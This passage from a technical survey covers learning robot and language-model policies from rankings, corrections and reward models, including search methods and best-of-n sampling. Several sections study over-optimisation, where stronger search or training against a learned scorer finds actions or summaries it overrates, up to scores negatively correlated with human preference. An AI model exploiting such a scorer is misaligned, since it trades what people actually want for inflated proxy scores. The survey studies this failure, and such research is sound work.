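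Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, train the reward by regression, which makes the role of the worse behaviour easy to see. For each ranked pair of behaviours, the target is k for every step of the better one and 0 for every step of the worse one:

average over the worse behaviour of R(s, a)² + average over the better behaviour of (R(s, a) − k)².

Without the first term, R = k would fit perfectly everywhere, which is the problem of uniform labels again. With both terms, the best value for any state and action is

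R = k × p_better / (p_better + p_worse),

where the two p's are how often each behaviour visits that state and takes that action. If k is 10 and the expert does something nine times as often as the learner, the reward for it is 9. If the learner comes to behave exactly like the expert, every reward becomes 5. The reward is then flat, but by that point the learner has nothing left to imitate.

The simplest version of this method ranks the expert's recordings above the learner's own attempts. Sikchi and colleagues also add rankings supplied by people or generated by a program. Their method can learn from recordings that show what happened but not which actions the expert took, whereas ordinary cloning needs those actions to copy. With a few such recordings, a simulated robot hand learned to reorient a pen, which none of the earlier methods in their comparison could do. Like D-REX, the method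 trains its policy by reinforcement learning, so it works only if the machine is allowed to explore.

### A demonstration as a choice

Cross-entropy and rankings both treat a demonstration as evidence that a person preferred one thing to another. Jeon, Milli and Dragan made this into a general theory in 2020, under the name reward-rational choice. As Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, set it out, each piece of feedback is a choice C from a set of options D, and the person makes it with probability

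P(C) = exp(β R(C)) / Σ exp(β R(C′)), with the sum over every option C′ in D.

The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one option has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 5. When β is 1 and the options are left, straight and right, the formula is the cross-entropy model with R in place of F. A comparison of two video clips is a choice from a set of two, and a demonstration is a choice from every behaviour the person could have shown.

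The theory also interprets praise differently, treating a reward of +1 as the person choosing the learner's behaviour over the behaviour they expected. Suppose the person expected the car to go straight and praised it for steering at 0.3. If F gives both angles the same score, the probability of praise is 0.5. Raising F(0.3) to 2 above F(0) increases the probability to 0.88. Under this model, uniformly positive labels carry information because each one includes an alternative that the person liked less. But the engineer has to know what that alternative was, and a recording of good driving doesn't include it.

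Demonstrations raise a practical problem, because the set of every possible behaviour is too large to add up when the reward is a neural network. Brown and colleagues sum only over behaviour that somebody has actually recorded. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner has done so far and ranks deliberately bad demonstrations below it. It can also use rankings among the demonstrations and ordinary comparisons between clips, all in the training of one reward network. For each behaviour τ that ranks above some others, the loss includes

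−log { exp(β R(τ)) / [exp(β R(τ)) + Σ exp(β R(τ′))] },

where the sum covers the behaviours τ′ that rank below it. A flat reward has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, for every such τ. Brown and colleagues proved that if the total loss is below log 2, the reward network puts every ranked pair in the right order.

Brown and colleagues also examined a simpler loss, in which the person picks any one of the good demonstrations over the learner's behaviour. Training then raises the reward of each demonstration in proportion to its current probability. If the network's random initial weights give two equally good demonstrations rewards of 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the increase and the second 27%, so training widens the arbitrary gap between them.

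The experiments compared LEOPARD with two other methods on four simulated control tasks, with 16 runs of each method. On Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, LEOPARD reached an average true reward of 5,650 with 4 demonstrations and 256 comparisons. The best version of the standard sequence, which first learns a reward from the demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons, reached 1,540. LEOPARD also beat both methods on the other three tasks when it had demonstrations and comparisons.

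It is less clear whether mixing kinds of feedback is better than collecting more of one kind. Eight demonstrations with no comparisons scored 5,020 on Half Cheetah, within the mixture's range of error, and demonstrations alone did best on two of the other tasks. All the feedback was synthetic. Brown and colleagues generated the comparisons from the true reward function and took the demonstrations from programs trained on it, so the choices fitted the theory far better than a real person's would.

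### Keeping a clone and adding the feedback

Another approach is to train a clone in the ordinary way and let the feedback model change it only where it has a reason to. Let π_clone(a) be the probability that the clone takes action a. The new policy π maximises

Σ π(a) F(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_clone(a)].

The first sum is the average predicted score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β here sets the penalty for moving away from the clone. To find the maximum, set the slope with respect to each π(a) equal to the same constant, since the probabilities must add up to 1. This gives

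F(a) − β log[π(a) / π_clone(a)] = constant,

and therefore

π(a) is proportional to π_clone(a) × exp(F(a)/β).

If F is flat, exp(F/β) is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves π = π_clone. The procedure does reproduce behavioural cloning from uniform labels, but all the information comes from the clone. In the example with three actions, suppose a feedback model has learned from graded labels that going straight is better than the driver's habits suggest:

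| Policy | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, or any flat F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| F = 1 for straight and 0 for the others, β = 1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The same F, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The clone also limits the damage from a scorer that fits uniform labels in a harmful way. Suppose the clone's steering angles follow a bell curve around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and F is 1 + (a − 0.3)², the function from the earlier table that gives its lowest score to the correct angle. With a β of 1, the new policy is still a bell curve around 0.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.101. At a β of 0.02, the scorer cancels the clone's peak at 0.3, and every angle becomes equally likely. Below that, the most extreme angles become the most likely. The clone therefore protects the policy only if β is large relative to the errors in F.

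A feedback model can also select which actions a policy should clone. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) started with a cloned policy that followed written instructions in three simulated settings: a text-based kitchen, science tasks, and street navigation using real panoramic photographs. They ran the policy, converted its observations into text, and prompted a large language model to identify which steps were productive. If the instruction was to put a clean slice of lettuce in the refrigerator, carrying the lettuce to the sink would count as productive, but cooking it would not.

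The yes-or-no answers trained a much smaller feedback model. The policy then acted again, the feedback model selected the steps it predicted were productive, and the policy trained on those steps with the standard cloning loss. No gradient passes through the feedback model, so it only has to sort good steps from bad ones. The steps that the language model rejected serve as the negative examples. If the feedback model approved every step, the policy would clone its own behaviour, which on average would leave it unchanged.

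In all three settings, the new policy completed more tasks than the clone it started from. It also did better than a policy that imitated actions the language model proposed directly, given the same amount of language-model output. The gap was widest on the science tasks, which had the most possible actions. Zhong and colleagues say this is because criticising an action is easier there than finding the right one. In environments the feedback model had not been trained on, one further round of selecting and cloning raised task completion by 3.5 to 12.0%. All the labels came from a language model, so the results do not show how many human judgements the method would need.

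### Corrections that rule out actions

When a person corrects a robot as it works, the data pair each rejected action with a better one. Giving the two actions opposite labels supplies contrast, but only at those two points. A scorer can rank the person's action above the robot's and still give the highest score to a third action far from both.

Li and colleagues get more information from each correction with CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). Each correction defines a set of acceptable actions, and training raises the total probability the policy gives to that set. One version of the set contains every action closer to the person's action than to the robot's. If the robot steers at 0 and the person changes this to 0.3, the set is everything above 0.15. If the robot later steers at 0.5 and the person changes this to 0.3, the set is everything below 0.4. Together,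 the two corrections leave the range from 0.15 to 0.4. With more than one action dimension, CLIC narrows each set to a cone that points in the direction of the correction.

A set can contain the correct angle even when the person makes a mistake. If the person had overshot and chosen 0.4 the first time, the set would have been everything above 0.2, which still includes the correct angle, whereas cloning would have taken 0.4 as the target.

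A second version of CLIC uses a ball around the person's action, with a radius that is a fraction of the distance to the robot's action. As that fraction shrinks to zero, only the person's action remains in the ball, and the method becomes behavioural cloning. The policy has the same energy-based form as in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, so one network can learn from both exact demonstrations and vaguer feedback.

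Li and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robot tasks, using a scripted expert instead of a human teacher. When the corrections were exact, the two versions of CLIC succeeded 95% and 97% of the time on average. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in small steps, reached 96%. Implicit behavioural cloning averaged 58% and never succeeded on a task with two robot arms. Florence and colleagues had reported much better results for it on their own tasks, and Li and colleagues note that its training is sensitive to the choice of counter-examples. A method that only lowered the energy of the expert's action and raised the energy of the robot's action succeeded 44% of the time on one task and never on the other three, which supports the case against relying on isolated pairs.

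With random errors in the corrections, both versions of CLIC still averaged above 90%, while the diffusion policy fell to 34%. In a third test, the corrections gave only the right direction, with a small fixed step. The version with cones averaged 93%, but the version with balls failed on every task. The toy problem shows why the balls failed. If the robot steers at 0 and the correction moves it to 0.1, the ball reaches no further than 0.2 and excludes the best angle. The set of angles closer to 0.1 than to 0 includes it. The sets therefore have to suit the kind of feedback. Li and colleagues could easily arrange this because their expert was scripted, so they knew in advance what kind of errors its corrections would contain.

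*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion policies that plan a short sequence of actions at a time. The set of acceptable sequences grows with the distance between the rejected sequence and the corrected one, so a small correction constrains the policy more than a large one.

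## 2018 to 2026: Finding the best action when actions are continuous

A program cannot score every possible value of a continuous action, so it has to search for the best one. Beck and colleagues had FNet score a list of steering angles, which works when the action is a single angle. A robot arm needs several values at once, and robotics researchers have tried other kinds of search.

### Four kinds of search

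A fixed grid divides each dimension of the action into bins and scores every combination. With 100 bins per dimension, a steering angle takes 100 evaluations of F. An arm with seven joints takes 100⁷, or 10¹⁴. At a million evaluations per second, one decision would take about three years.

Sampling with re-ranking avoids this growth by starting from a policy, usually a behavioural clone with some randomness in its output. The policy proposes K actions, F scores them, and the program picks the one with the best score. This takes K evaluations however many dimensions the action has, but the result can't be better than the best proposal.

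The cross-entropy method (a search procedure, not the loss function of the same name) draws a batch of actions, keeps the few with the highest scores, and fits a bell curve to those. It then draws the next batch from that curve and repeats the process. Suppose the first batch in the toy steering problem is −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A perfect scorer gives its highest scores to 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so most of the next batch falls between 0.2 and 0.6.

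Gradient ascent searches for a high-scoring action by following the slope of F, adjusting every dimension of the action at once. Langevin sampling adds a little random noise to each gradient step so that the search can escape small peaks. With the right amount of noise, the search spends more time at actions with higher scores instead of settling on the nearest peak.

| Search | Evaluations of F per decision | What it requires of F |
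|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, 100 bins per dimension | 100 for one steering angle, 10¹⁴ for seven joints | Good scores over the whole range |
| Sampling with re-ranking | One per proposal | A good ranking of the policy's own proposals |
| Cross-entropy method | Batch size times number of rounds | Good scores wherever the batches fall, and peaks wide enough for a sample to hit |
| Gradient ascent or Langevin steps | A forward and a backward pass per step | A derivative, with accurate slopes along the path |

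### A false second peak

So far the toy scorer has had one peak. Suppose now that it has learned the right curve except near −0.7, where it badly overrates the steering:

F(a) = 1 − (a − 0.3)² + 1.2 exp(−50(a + 0.7)²).

The true best angle is still 0.3, where the predicted score is 1. The false peak is at about −0.68, where the predicted score is 1.22 but the true score is 0.03.

With small steps, gradient ascent from −0.2 ends at 0.3. From −0.6 it ends at −0.68, because the slope at −0.6 is −5.5, which moves the search left. The predicted score rises from 0.92 to 1.22, while the true score falls from 0.19 to 0.03. Every search that starts to the left of about −0.46 ends at the false peak. The sharp peak also limits the step size. Steps of 0.25 times the slope worked on the smooth curve, but from −0.6 such a step would move the steering by almost 1.4, past the end of its range.

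A coarse grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 misses both peaks and selects 0.5, which has a true score of 0.96. A grid of 100 bins takes 20 times as much computation, but it finds the false peak and selects −0.69, which has a true score of 0.02.

The same thing happens with random angles. F is above 1 only between about −0.74 and −0.62, which is 6% of the range, and any angle from that stretch beats any angle from outside it. The chance of drawing at least one grows quickly with the number of samples:

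| Random angles scored | Chance that at least one falls in the overrated stretch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

This is over-optimisation, which researchers have also measured in language models. A more thorough search finds actions with higher predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

The source of the samples therefore matters as much as their number. If a cloned policy proposes angles from a bell curve centred at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the overrated stretch is more than eight standard deviations away, so the program could rank thousands of proposals without any coming from there. The cross-entropy method has no such protection if its first batch covers the whole range. It can also fit a bell curve centred between two peaks. If the best two angles in a batch are −0.65 and 0.2, the centre is −0.225, which is near neither peak.

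A policy trained through F does its search only once, during training. But if it starts at −0.6, it can settle at the false peak, and it will then repeat the mistake until somebody retrains it.

But sharing weights across states gives the policy some protection from false peaks. Suppose it uses one steering angle for ten similar frames, and F has the false peak in only one of them. At an angle of −0.6, the slope of F is 1.8 in nine frames and −5.5 in the tenth. The average is about 1.1, so training moves the policy to the right, away from the false peak. A separate search on the tenth frame from the same starting angle would go to the false peak. If F made the same error in all ten frames, averaging would not help.

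### QT-Opt: 128 evaluations per movement

Most of the experiments with these searches used scorers trained on something other than human scores. Their results are still useful for understanding the searches, because a search uses only the numbers the scorer outputs, but they are less useful for predicting how accurate a scorer trained on human scores would be.

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-function for picking up objects from a bin. Seven robots made over 580,000 attempts. The reward was 1 if the robot ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step. The robots checked the outcome automatically, without human scoring.

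Each action consisted of eight numbers that specified how to move and rotate the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to end the attempt. To choose an action, the program ran two rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 64 samples per round, and fitted the bell curve to the best six. This took 128 evaluations, whereas a grid with only two values for each number would need 256.

Kalashnikov and colleagues considered two ways to avoid searching. One was to train a policy through the Q-function, as DDPG does, but they regarded such methods as notoriously unstable, and repeated tuning was impractical at this scale. The other was to restrict the Q-function to a shape with a single peak, so the best action could be calculated directly. That shape doesn't suit grasping, because when there are two objects in the bin, reaching for either one is better than reaching for the gap between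 them.

The same search also helped compute training targets, because a Q-function's target includes the value of the best next action. The search favours actions whose values the network overestimates, so inflated values can become targets. To reduce this risk, Kalashnikov and colleagues kept two older copies of the network. One copy chose the next action, and the target used the lower of the two copies' values for it.

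Trained only on data from earlier policies, the robots succeeded in 87% of grasps on objects they had not seen before. Training continued with another 28,000 grasps made using the current policy, which raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new grasps quickly corrected scores that had been too high. In the toy problem, the car would steer at −0.68 and receive a score of 0.03, which would show that the peak was false. A feedback model trained once on fixed recordings, like FNet, cannot be corrected this way.

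An earlier grasping system succeeded 78% of the time when trained on 900,000 of its own grasps, and 67% when trained on an adapted version of the QT-Opt data. The difference between its results and QT-Opt's can't be attributed to the search, because the earlier system considered only the next grasp and didn't control when the gripper opened or closed.

### Sampling and slopes in more dimensions

Florence and colleagues' implicit policies also have to search, in their case for the action with the lowest energy. The policies are trained on human actions, without human scores. The researchers compared three ways of searching.

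Their derivative-free method resembles the cross-entropy method. It starts with 16,384 random actions, computes their energies and converts these into probabilities, with lower energies giving higher probabilities. It then draws 16,384 actions from this set according to those probabilities, so good actions appear several times and bad ones mostly disappear, and adds random noise to every action. It repeats these steps once with half as much noise, then scores the actions a third time and takes the most probable one, for a total of 49,152 evaluations. Because the method keeps a whole set of actions instead of fitting a single bell curve, it can follow two peaks at once.

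The Langevin method changes an action ã by

ã ← ã − λ(½ dE/dã + ω),

where E is the energy, λ is the step size and ω is random noise. On standard tasks with human demonstrations, it took 100 steps to produce each counter-example in training and twice as many steps to choose an action at run time.

On the simulated particle task, the derivative-free method failed once the action had more than five dimensions. The Langevin method produced the reliable results described earlier, with up to 16 dimensions, and sometimes succeeded with 32.

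A rough calculation shows why random sampling fails so suddenly as dimensions are added. Suppose a sample is useful only if it falls in the right tenth of the range in every dimension. With four dimensions, one random sample in 10,000 is useful, so the 16,384 samples include 1.6 useful ones on average. With five dimensions the average is 0.16, and with six it is 0.016. Later rounds can only refine what the first round found. A slope, by contrast, gives a direction of improvement in every dimension, even from a poor starting action.

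However, the noise had no effect if the slopes were too large and swamped them if they were too small. Florence and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss whenever the energy's slope with respect to any part of the action exceeded 1. This penalty would discourage a scorer from having a peak as sharp as the false one at −0.7. Training was also slower, with the implicit network running at 17.9 steps per second on one task, compared with 101.3 for an explicit policy.

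The third method sampled one dimension at a time, with a separate network for each. Seven dimensions with 100 samples each would then take 700 evaluations per round instead of 10¹⁴. This method also worked reliably with 16 dimensions and needed no slopes. Scoring is harder, though, because the first network has to score the first number in the action before the program has chosen the others. The separate networks also take a lot of memory.

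*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) found similar limits in its own implementations. Derivative-free search did poorly in a simulated kitchen with nine-dimensional actions, where it sometimes completed two tasks but never more. It also reached only a rudimentary level in a video game with three-dimensional actions, so the number of dimensions wasn't the only difficulty. Langevin training had a different problem. The search that produces the counter-examples improves as the energy function does, so the counter-examples gradually become less clearly bad.

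The search can be fast when the action has few dimensions. On the real robot, with two-dimensional actions, Florence and colleagues used 1,024 samples and three rounds of scoring. Choosing an action took 7.22 milliseconds, compared with 3.49 for the explicit policy. Doubling the number of samples raised the time only to 9.25 milliseconds, because the program processes the camera image once and runs only the small last part of the network for each candidate action. FNet also received the steering angle late in the network, so it could have saved time in the same way.

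### Ranking a robot policy's proposals

Large robot policies trained on many people's demonstrations can follow written instructions, but they often fail at details such as where to grip an object. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) improved such policies without retraining them. Its method, V-GPS (Value-Guided Policy Steering), samples several actions from the policy and ranks them with a separately trained Q-function. The robot can then take the top-ranked action or draw one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). A larger β gives less weight to differences in Q, so the chosen actions follow the policy's original distribution more closely.

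Nakamoto and colleagues trained the Q-function on recordings of people operating robots, without anyone scoring the actions. They treated every recording as a success and gave its last three steps a higher reward than the rest. An action therefore gets a higher value if it tends to bring the end of the task closer.

They also wanted the scorer to be robust to unfamiliar actions, so they trained it with Cal-QL, an algorithm that lowers the values of actions sampled from a policy and raises those of the recorded actions. It stops lowering a value once that value drops below a reference policy's, which keeps values from becoming needlessly low. In the toy problem, this training would lower the peak at −0.7 if the training policy sometimes steered there but no driver had. It also supplies some of the contrast between actions that is missing from recordings of successful attempts.

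On a real robot arm, V-GPS raised the average success rate over six tasks from 24% to 44%. The gains were largest where timing mattered. The original policy often dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and ranking its proposals raised the success rate on that task from 35% to 70%. The success rate for placing a sweet potato on a cloth rose only from 30% to 35%. In simulation, the same Q-function raised the average success rate of all five policies tested, though one improved by only one percentage point.

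The method needs a policy that gives varied proposals. If all of them grip the pepper in the wrong place, ranking can't help.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) generates more varied candidate actions quickly. Its base policy is OpenVLA, a network with seven billion weights that turns a camera image and a written instruction into a seven-number action. Because running OpenVLA many times is slow, RoboMonkey runs it a few times, decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open, and fits a bell curve to the other six numbers. It then draws new candidates from that curve with almost no computation, and a second large network picks the best.

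Kwok and colleagues tested how much drawing more samples could improve the actions. For each of 1,000 recorded situations, they drew up to 10,000 actions and assumed a perfect scorer that always picked the one closest to a human expert's action. With 10,000 samples, the error was 59.3% lower than with OpenVLA's single attempt. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of samples. If that held from the first sample onward, each tenfold increase would cut the error by about a fifth.

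These figures are an upper limit. More samples can only help with a perfect scorer, but with a real one they also raise the chance of picking an action that it scores too highly.

RoboMonkey's scorer learned from 20 million synthetic comparisons. For each recorded situation, the policy proposed several actions, and a program compared them in pairs, marking the action closer to the expert's as the winner. The scorer trained on these pairs with a version of the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons. The labels measure distance from a demonstration rather than human preference. If the expert went round an obstacle on the left, an equally good route on the right would lose to a slightly worse attempt at the left.

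In simulation, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of attempts at four tasks, nine percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. On a real arm, with unfamiliar objects and instructions, its success rate was 25 points higher than OpenVLA's, based on 40 attempts per method. The whole system made about 1.5 decisions per second on one high-end graphics processor.

Kwok and colleagues also reported that adding V-GPS to OpenVLA made it worse in simulation, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had found a small improvement. The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Both teams used the same four tasks with this arm, but OpenVLA's success rate without any ranking was 5% according to Nakamoto and colleagues and about 38% based on Kwok and colleagues' figures. Their set-ups must have differed in some important way.

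### Ranking against gradient steps on the same proposals

Each study above used one search method or compared methods that started from random actions. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking with gradient ascent when both started from proposals by the same frozen policy. Its framework is called generative predictive control.

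A world model and a reward model can together score a proposed sequence of actions by its predicted consequences. The world model W is a network that predicts what will happen if the sequence a is carried out in situation s. The reward model R scores that prediction, so the score of a is R(W(s, a)). Ranking computes this score for K proposals and picks the best. Gradient search starts with one proposal and improves it over M steps, using gradients backpropagated through R and W. The combined method improves each of K proposals for M steps and then picks the best, which requires K × M evaluations.

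The main test was to push a T-shaped block to a target position in simulation. The score measures how much the block overlaps the target, with 1 for a perfect match. In one version, the program received the block's exact position. In the other, it had only camera images, and the world model had to generate images of future states.

| Method | Score with exact positions | Score with images | Time per decision with images |
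|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.812 | 0.642 | 0.5 s |
| Rank 100 proposals | 0.898 | 0.739 | 11.7 s |
| Rank 1,000 proposals | 0.932 | Not tested | – |
| Rank 5,000 proposals | 0.934 | Not tested | – |
| Improve 1 proposal by gradient | 0.886 (30 steps) | 0.791 (25 steps) | 39.1 s |
| Improve 10 proposals by gradient, then rank | 0.912 (30 steps) | 0.882 (25 steps) | 374.1 s |

With exact positions, ranking 1,000 proposals did better than any of the gradient methods. Ranking 5,000 barely improved the score, perhaps because it was already close to the 0.952 that Qi and colleagues reached by planning with the simulator instead of the world model. With images, gradient search did better than ranking, and combining the two did best.

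However, the image results don't compare the methods at equal computing time. A gradient step took about 1.5 seconds, while ranking one more proposal took about 0.11 seconds. In the 39 seconds that gradient search used, the program could have ranked over 300 proposals. Nobody tested that many, so ranking might have matched gradient search. Gradient steps also have to run one after another, whereas a program can evaluate many proposals in parallel. At over six minutes per decision, the combined method is far too slow for a working robot.

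Both searches depended on the policy. Qi and colleagues found that without its proposals, the cross-entropy method, a related sampling method and gradient ascent all scored below 0.2 on the task with images. The policy therefore saved time and also kept the search in a region where the predictions were reliable and the local maxima were good actions. The world model also needed examples of bad actions. Adding recordings of random movements to its training data improved the results by about 10 percentage points.

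Gradient search also required more of the world model than ranking did. The model generates images from random noise, and gradient search failed unless Qi and colleagues fixed the noise, because otherwise the slopes varied randomly between steps. Ranking can also use a scorer that has no slopes. In one variant, a commercial language model that accepts images picked the best of ten predicted outcomes. In the others, the reward model learned from measurements such as the distance between the block and its target, so this comparison does not test human scores either.

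More recent systems combine the same parts in other ways. *LeFlow* (2026) uses one network to generate complete paths to a goal in a compressed representation of the world. Some of these paths pass through states that no sequence of actions could reach. LeFlow converts each path into actions, uses a frozen world model to predict where those actions would lead, and picks the candidate that ends closest to the goal. This ranking guards against the generator's mistakes, but the world model's predictions can also be wrong. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) also uses predictions to choose among a robot policy's actions, without improving them step by step.

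*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) adjusts the policy's weights at run time, rather than the action itself, by passing gradients back through a predicted sequence of events. This is the same policy training described earlier, but done for the current situation.

### CueLearner: predicting the correction itself

Gradient search differentiates a scorer to find which way to change an action, but a scorer can have accurate values and wrong slopes. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the direction directly. The trainer looks at an action and either marks it as already right or indicates which way to change it, for example "more to the left", without saying how far.

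Each label h is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of improvement, or zero if the action needs no change. The network φ learns by ordinary regression to make

Σᵢ |φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − εhᵢ|²

as small as possible, where ε is a step size that the engineer chooses. To improve an action, the program adds the predicted correction and then asks the network for another:

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ).

The process stops when the correction is very small or after a fixed number of steps. In the toy problem with an ε of 0.1, a perfect network would move the steering from −0.2 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1, then stop. Each step takes one forward pass because there is no score to differentiate.

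The step size limits the precision. Starting from −0.25, the same network would reach 0.25, overshoot to 0.35 and then alternate between the two. A real network will probably smooth over the sudden change in the labels around 0.3 and predict smaller corrections there, which lets the steering settle.

Schiavi and colleagues first used the network to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. They collected labels on random actions, trained the network, and used it to correct the learner's actions in every second episode. The learner stored what happened and learned from it in the usual way. After a set number of episodes, it continued without the corrections.

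They tried this on two simulated tasks. In a simplified game of billiards, the program chose the direction of each shot and got a reward for pocketing a ball. In the other, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything and got a reward only at the end. Programs supplied nearly all the labels, because the experiments needed far more than people could reasonably provide.

In billiards, 500 to 1,000 directional labels reduced the number of training steps by about a third. Scalar feedback, meaning a yes-or-no score for each action, needed five times as many labels to achieve the same speed-up. Demonstrations were no better than directional labels. In the navigation task, the learner made no progress without guidance, but 350 to 500 directional labels were enough. Scalar feedback needed almost ten times as many. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels here, probably because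 simply heading for the goal works well and is easy to copy.

The advantage over scalar feedback makes sense because, in billiards, an action got a positive score only if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction. A random shot is that close about once in 36 tries, so most labels would only mark the shot as wrong. Each directional label rules out half the circle. The saving might be smaller over graded scores like those Beck and colleagues collected, which carry more information than a yes or no, but Schiavi and colleagues didn't test them.

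Applying the corrections repeatedly causes a problem similar to covariate shift. The labels cover the actions that the original policy takes, and each correction moves the action further from these, so the next prediction is less reliable and the errors compound. The problem should be milder when the labels come from random actions, which cover the whole range. It is serious when someone adapts a trained policy, because the labels cluster around that policy's choices.

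Schiavi and colleagues used two remedies. They went back to the trainer for labels on the corrected actions and retrained the network, as DAgger does for policies. They also limited how far the final action could be from the policy's original one. In the toy problem, a limit of 0.2 around an original angle of 0.2 would keep the steering between 0 and 0.4. The limit excludes large improvements as well as large errors.

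After slight changes to the billiards game, such as tilting the table, the corrections recovered lost performance about ten times faster than further reinforcement learning. They did about as well as a network trained on exact corrections, but the limit of 1 degree or less prevented a full recovery. Rotating the four-legged robot's distance sensor readings by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 93% to 72%. With 500 labels and a limit of 60 degrees, the rate rose to 82%.

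The method failed when the robot moved to a very different environment with doorways and narrow corridors. To find out why, Schiavi and colleagues replaced the learned network with the planning program that had supplied the labels:

| Source of corrections | Largest change allowed | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% | 4% |
| Learned network | 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Learned network | 180° | 61% | 21% |
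| Planning program | 60° | 73% | 3% |
| Planning program | 180° | 93% | 3% |

Even the planning program helped only a little when its changes of direction were limited to 60 degrees, so the robot needed larger changes. But when the learned network was allowed to make large changes, collisions increased fivefold. The limit kept the network's errors small but did not make its corrections more accurate.

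In the last experiment, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They marked each action in the simulator as correct or indicated whether it should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. They collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes, trained a navigation policy with them, and ran it on a real four-legged robot. The robot got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. They did not use human labels to repeat the comparison with scalar feedback, so the five- and tenfold savings assume a trainer who always knows the right direction.

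## 2020 to 2026: Ranking and gradient training in text and image generation

A chatbot or an image generator can treat each request as a single decision, whereas a robot chooses a new action several times a second. The state s is the request, the action a is the whole answer or picture, and F(s, a) predicts how much a person would like the result. Researchers usually call F a reward model and train it on comparisons, with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. They use F to rank texts. Because pictures are continuous, they also use it as a loss for training image generators.

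### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses F as an action scorer for whole answers. A language model samples n answers to the same request, F scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The language model's weights stay the same, so an engineer can swap in a new F at any time. However, every request requires generating n answers and running F n times.

Developers can also do this sampling ahead of time. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta used best-of-n answers from its Llama 2 model as further training data, which teaches the model to give such answers directly. Another version of best-of-n picks the best continuation block by block as the model writes, and generally does as well as the standard method with a tenth of the samples.

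How far does this selection move the answers from the model's usual ones? The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also served as the penalty for leaving a clone. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives it. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers:

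log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u is −1/n. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| n | Divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate against one ordinary answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The last column gives the win rate measured by F's own scores. This rate equals n/(n + 1), because a fresh answer has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n others.

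Many earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that no two answers tie. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close for long texts, where a model rarely writes the same answer twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for other measures of divergence, and the result also covers image generators.

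The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n. With n = 16, an answer that the model gives once in a million tries can become at most 16 times as common. This limit provides the same protection that a cloned policy gave the steering scorer. Training against F does not limit how much more common an answer can become.

### Measuring over-optimisation

OpenAI ran the first large test of these ideas on text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and F learned from their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to maximise F's score minus a penalty for diverging from the original model.

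People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, which had only imitated human summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight model about 65% of the time.

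Stiennon and colleagues also tested how hard they could optimise against F before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies with different penalties and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, F predicted further improvement but the labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually F's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

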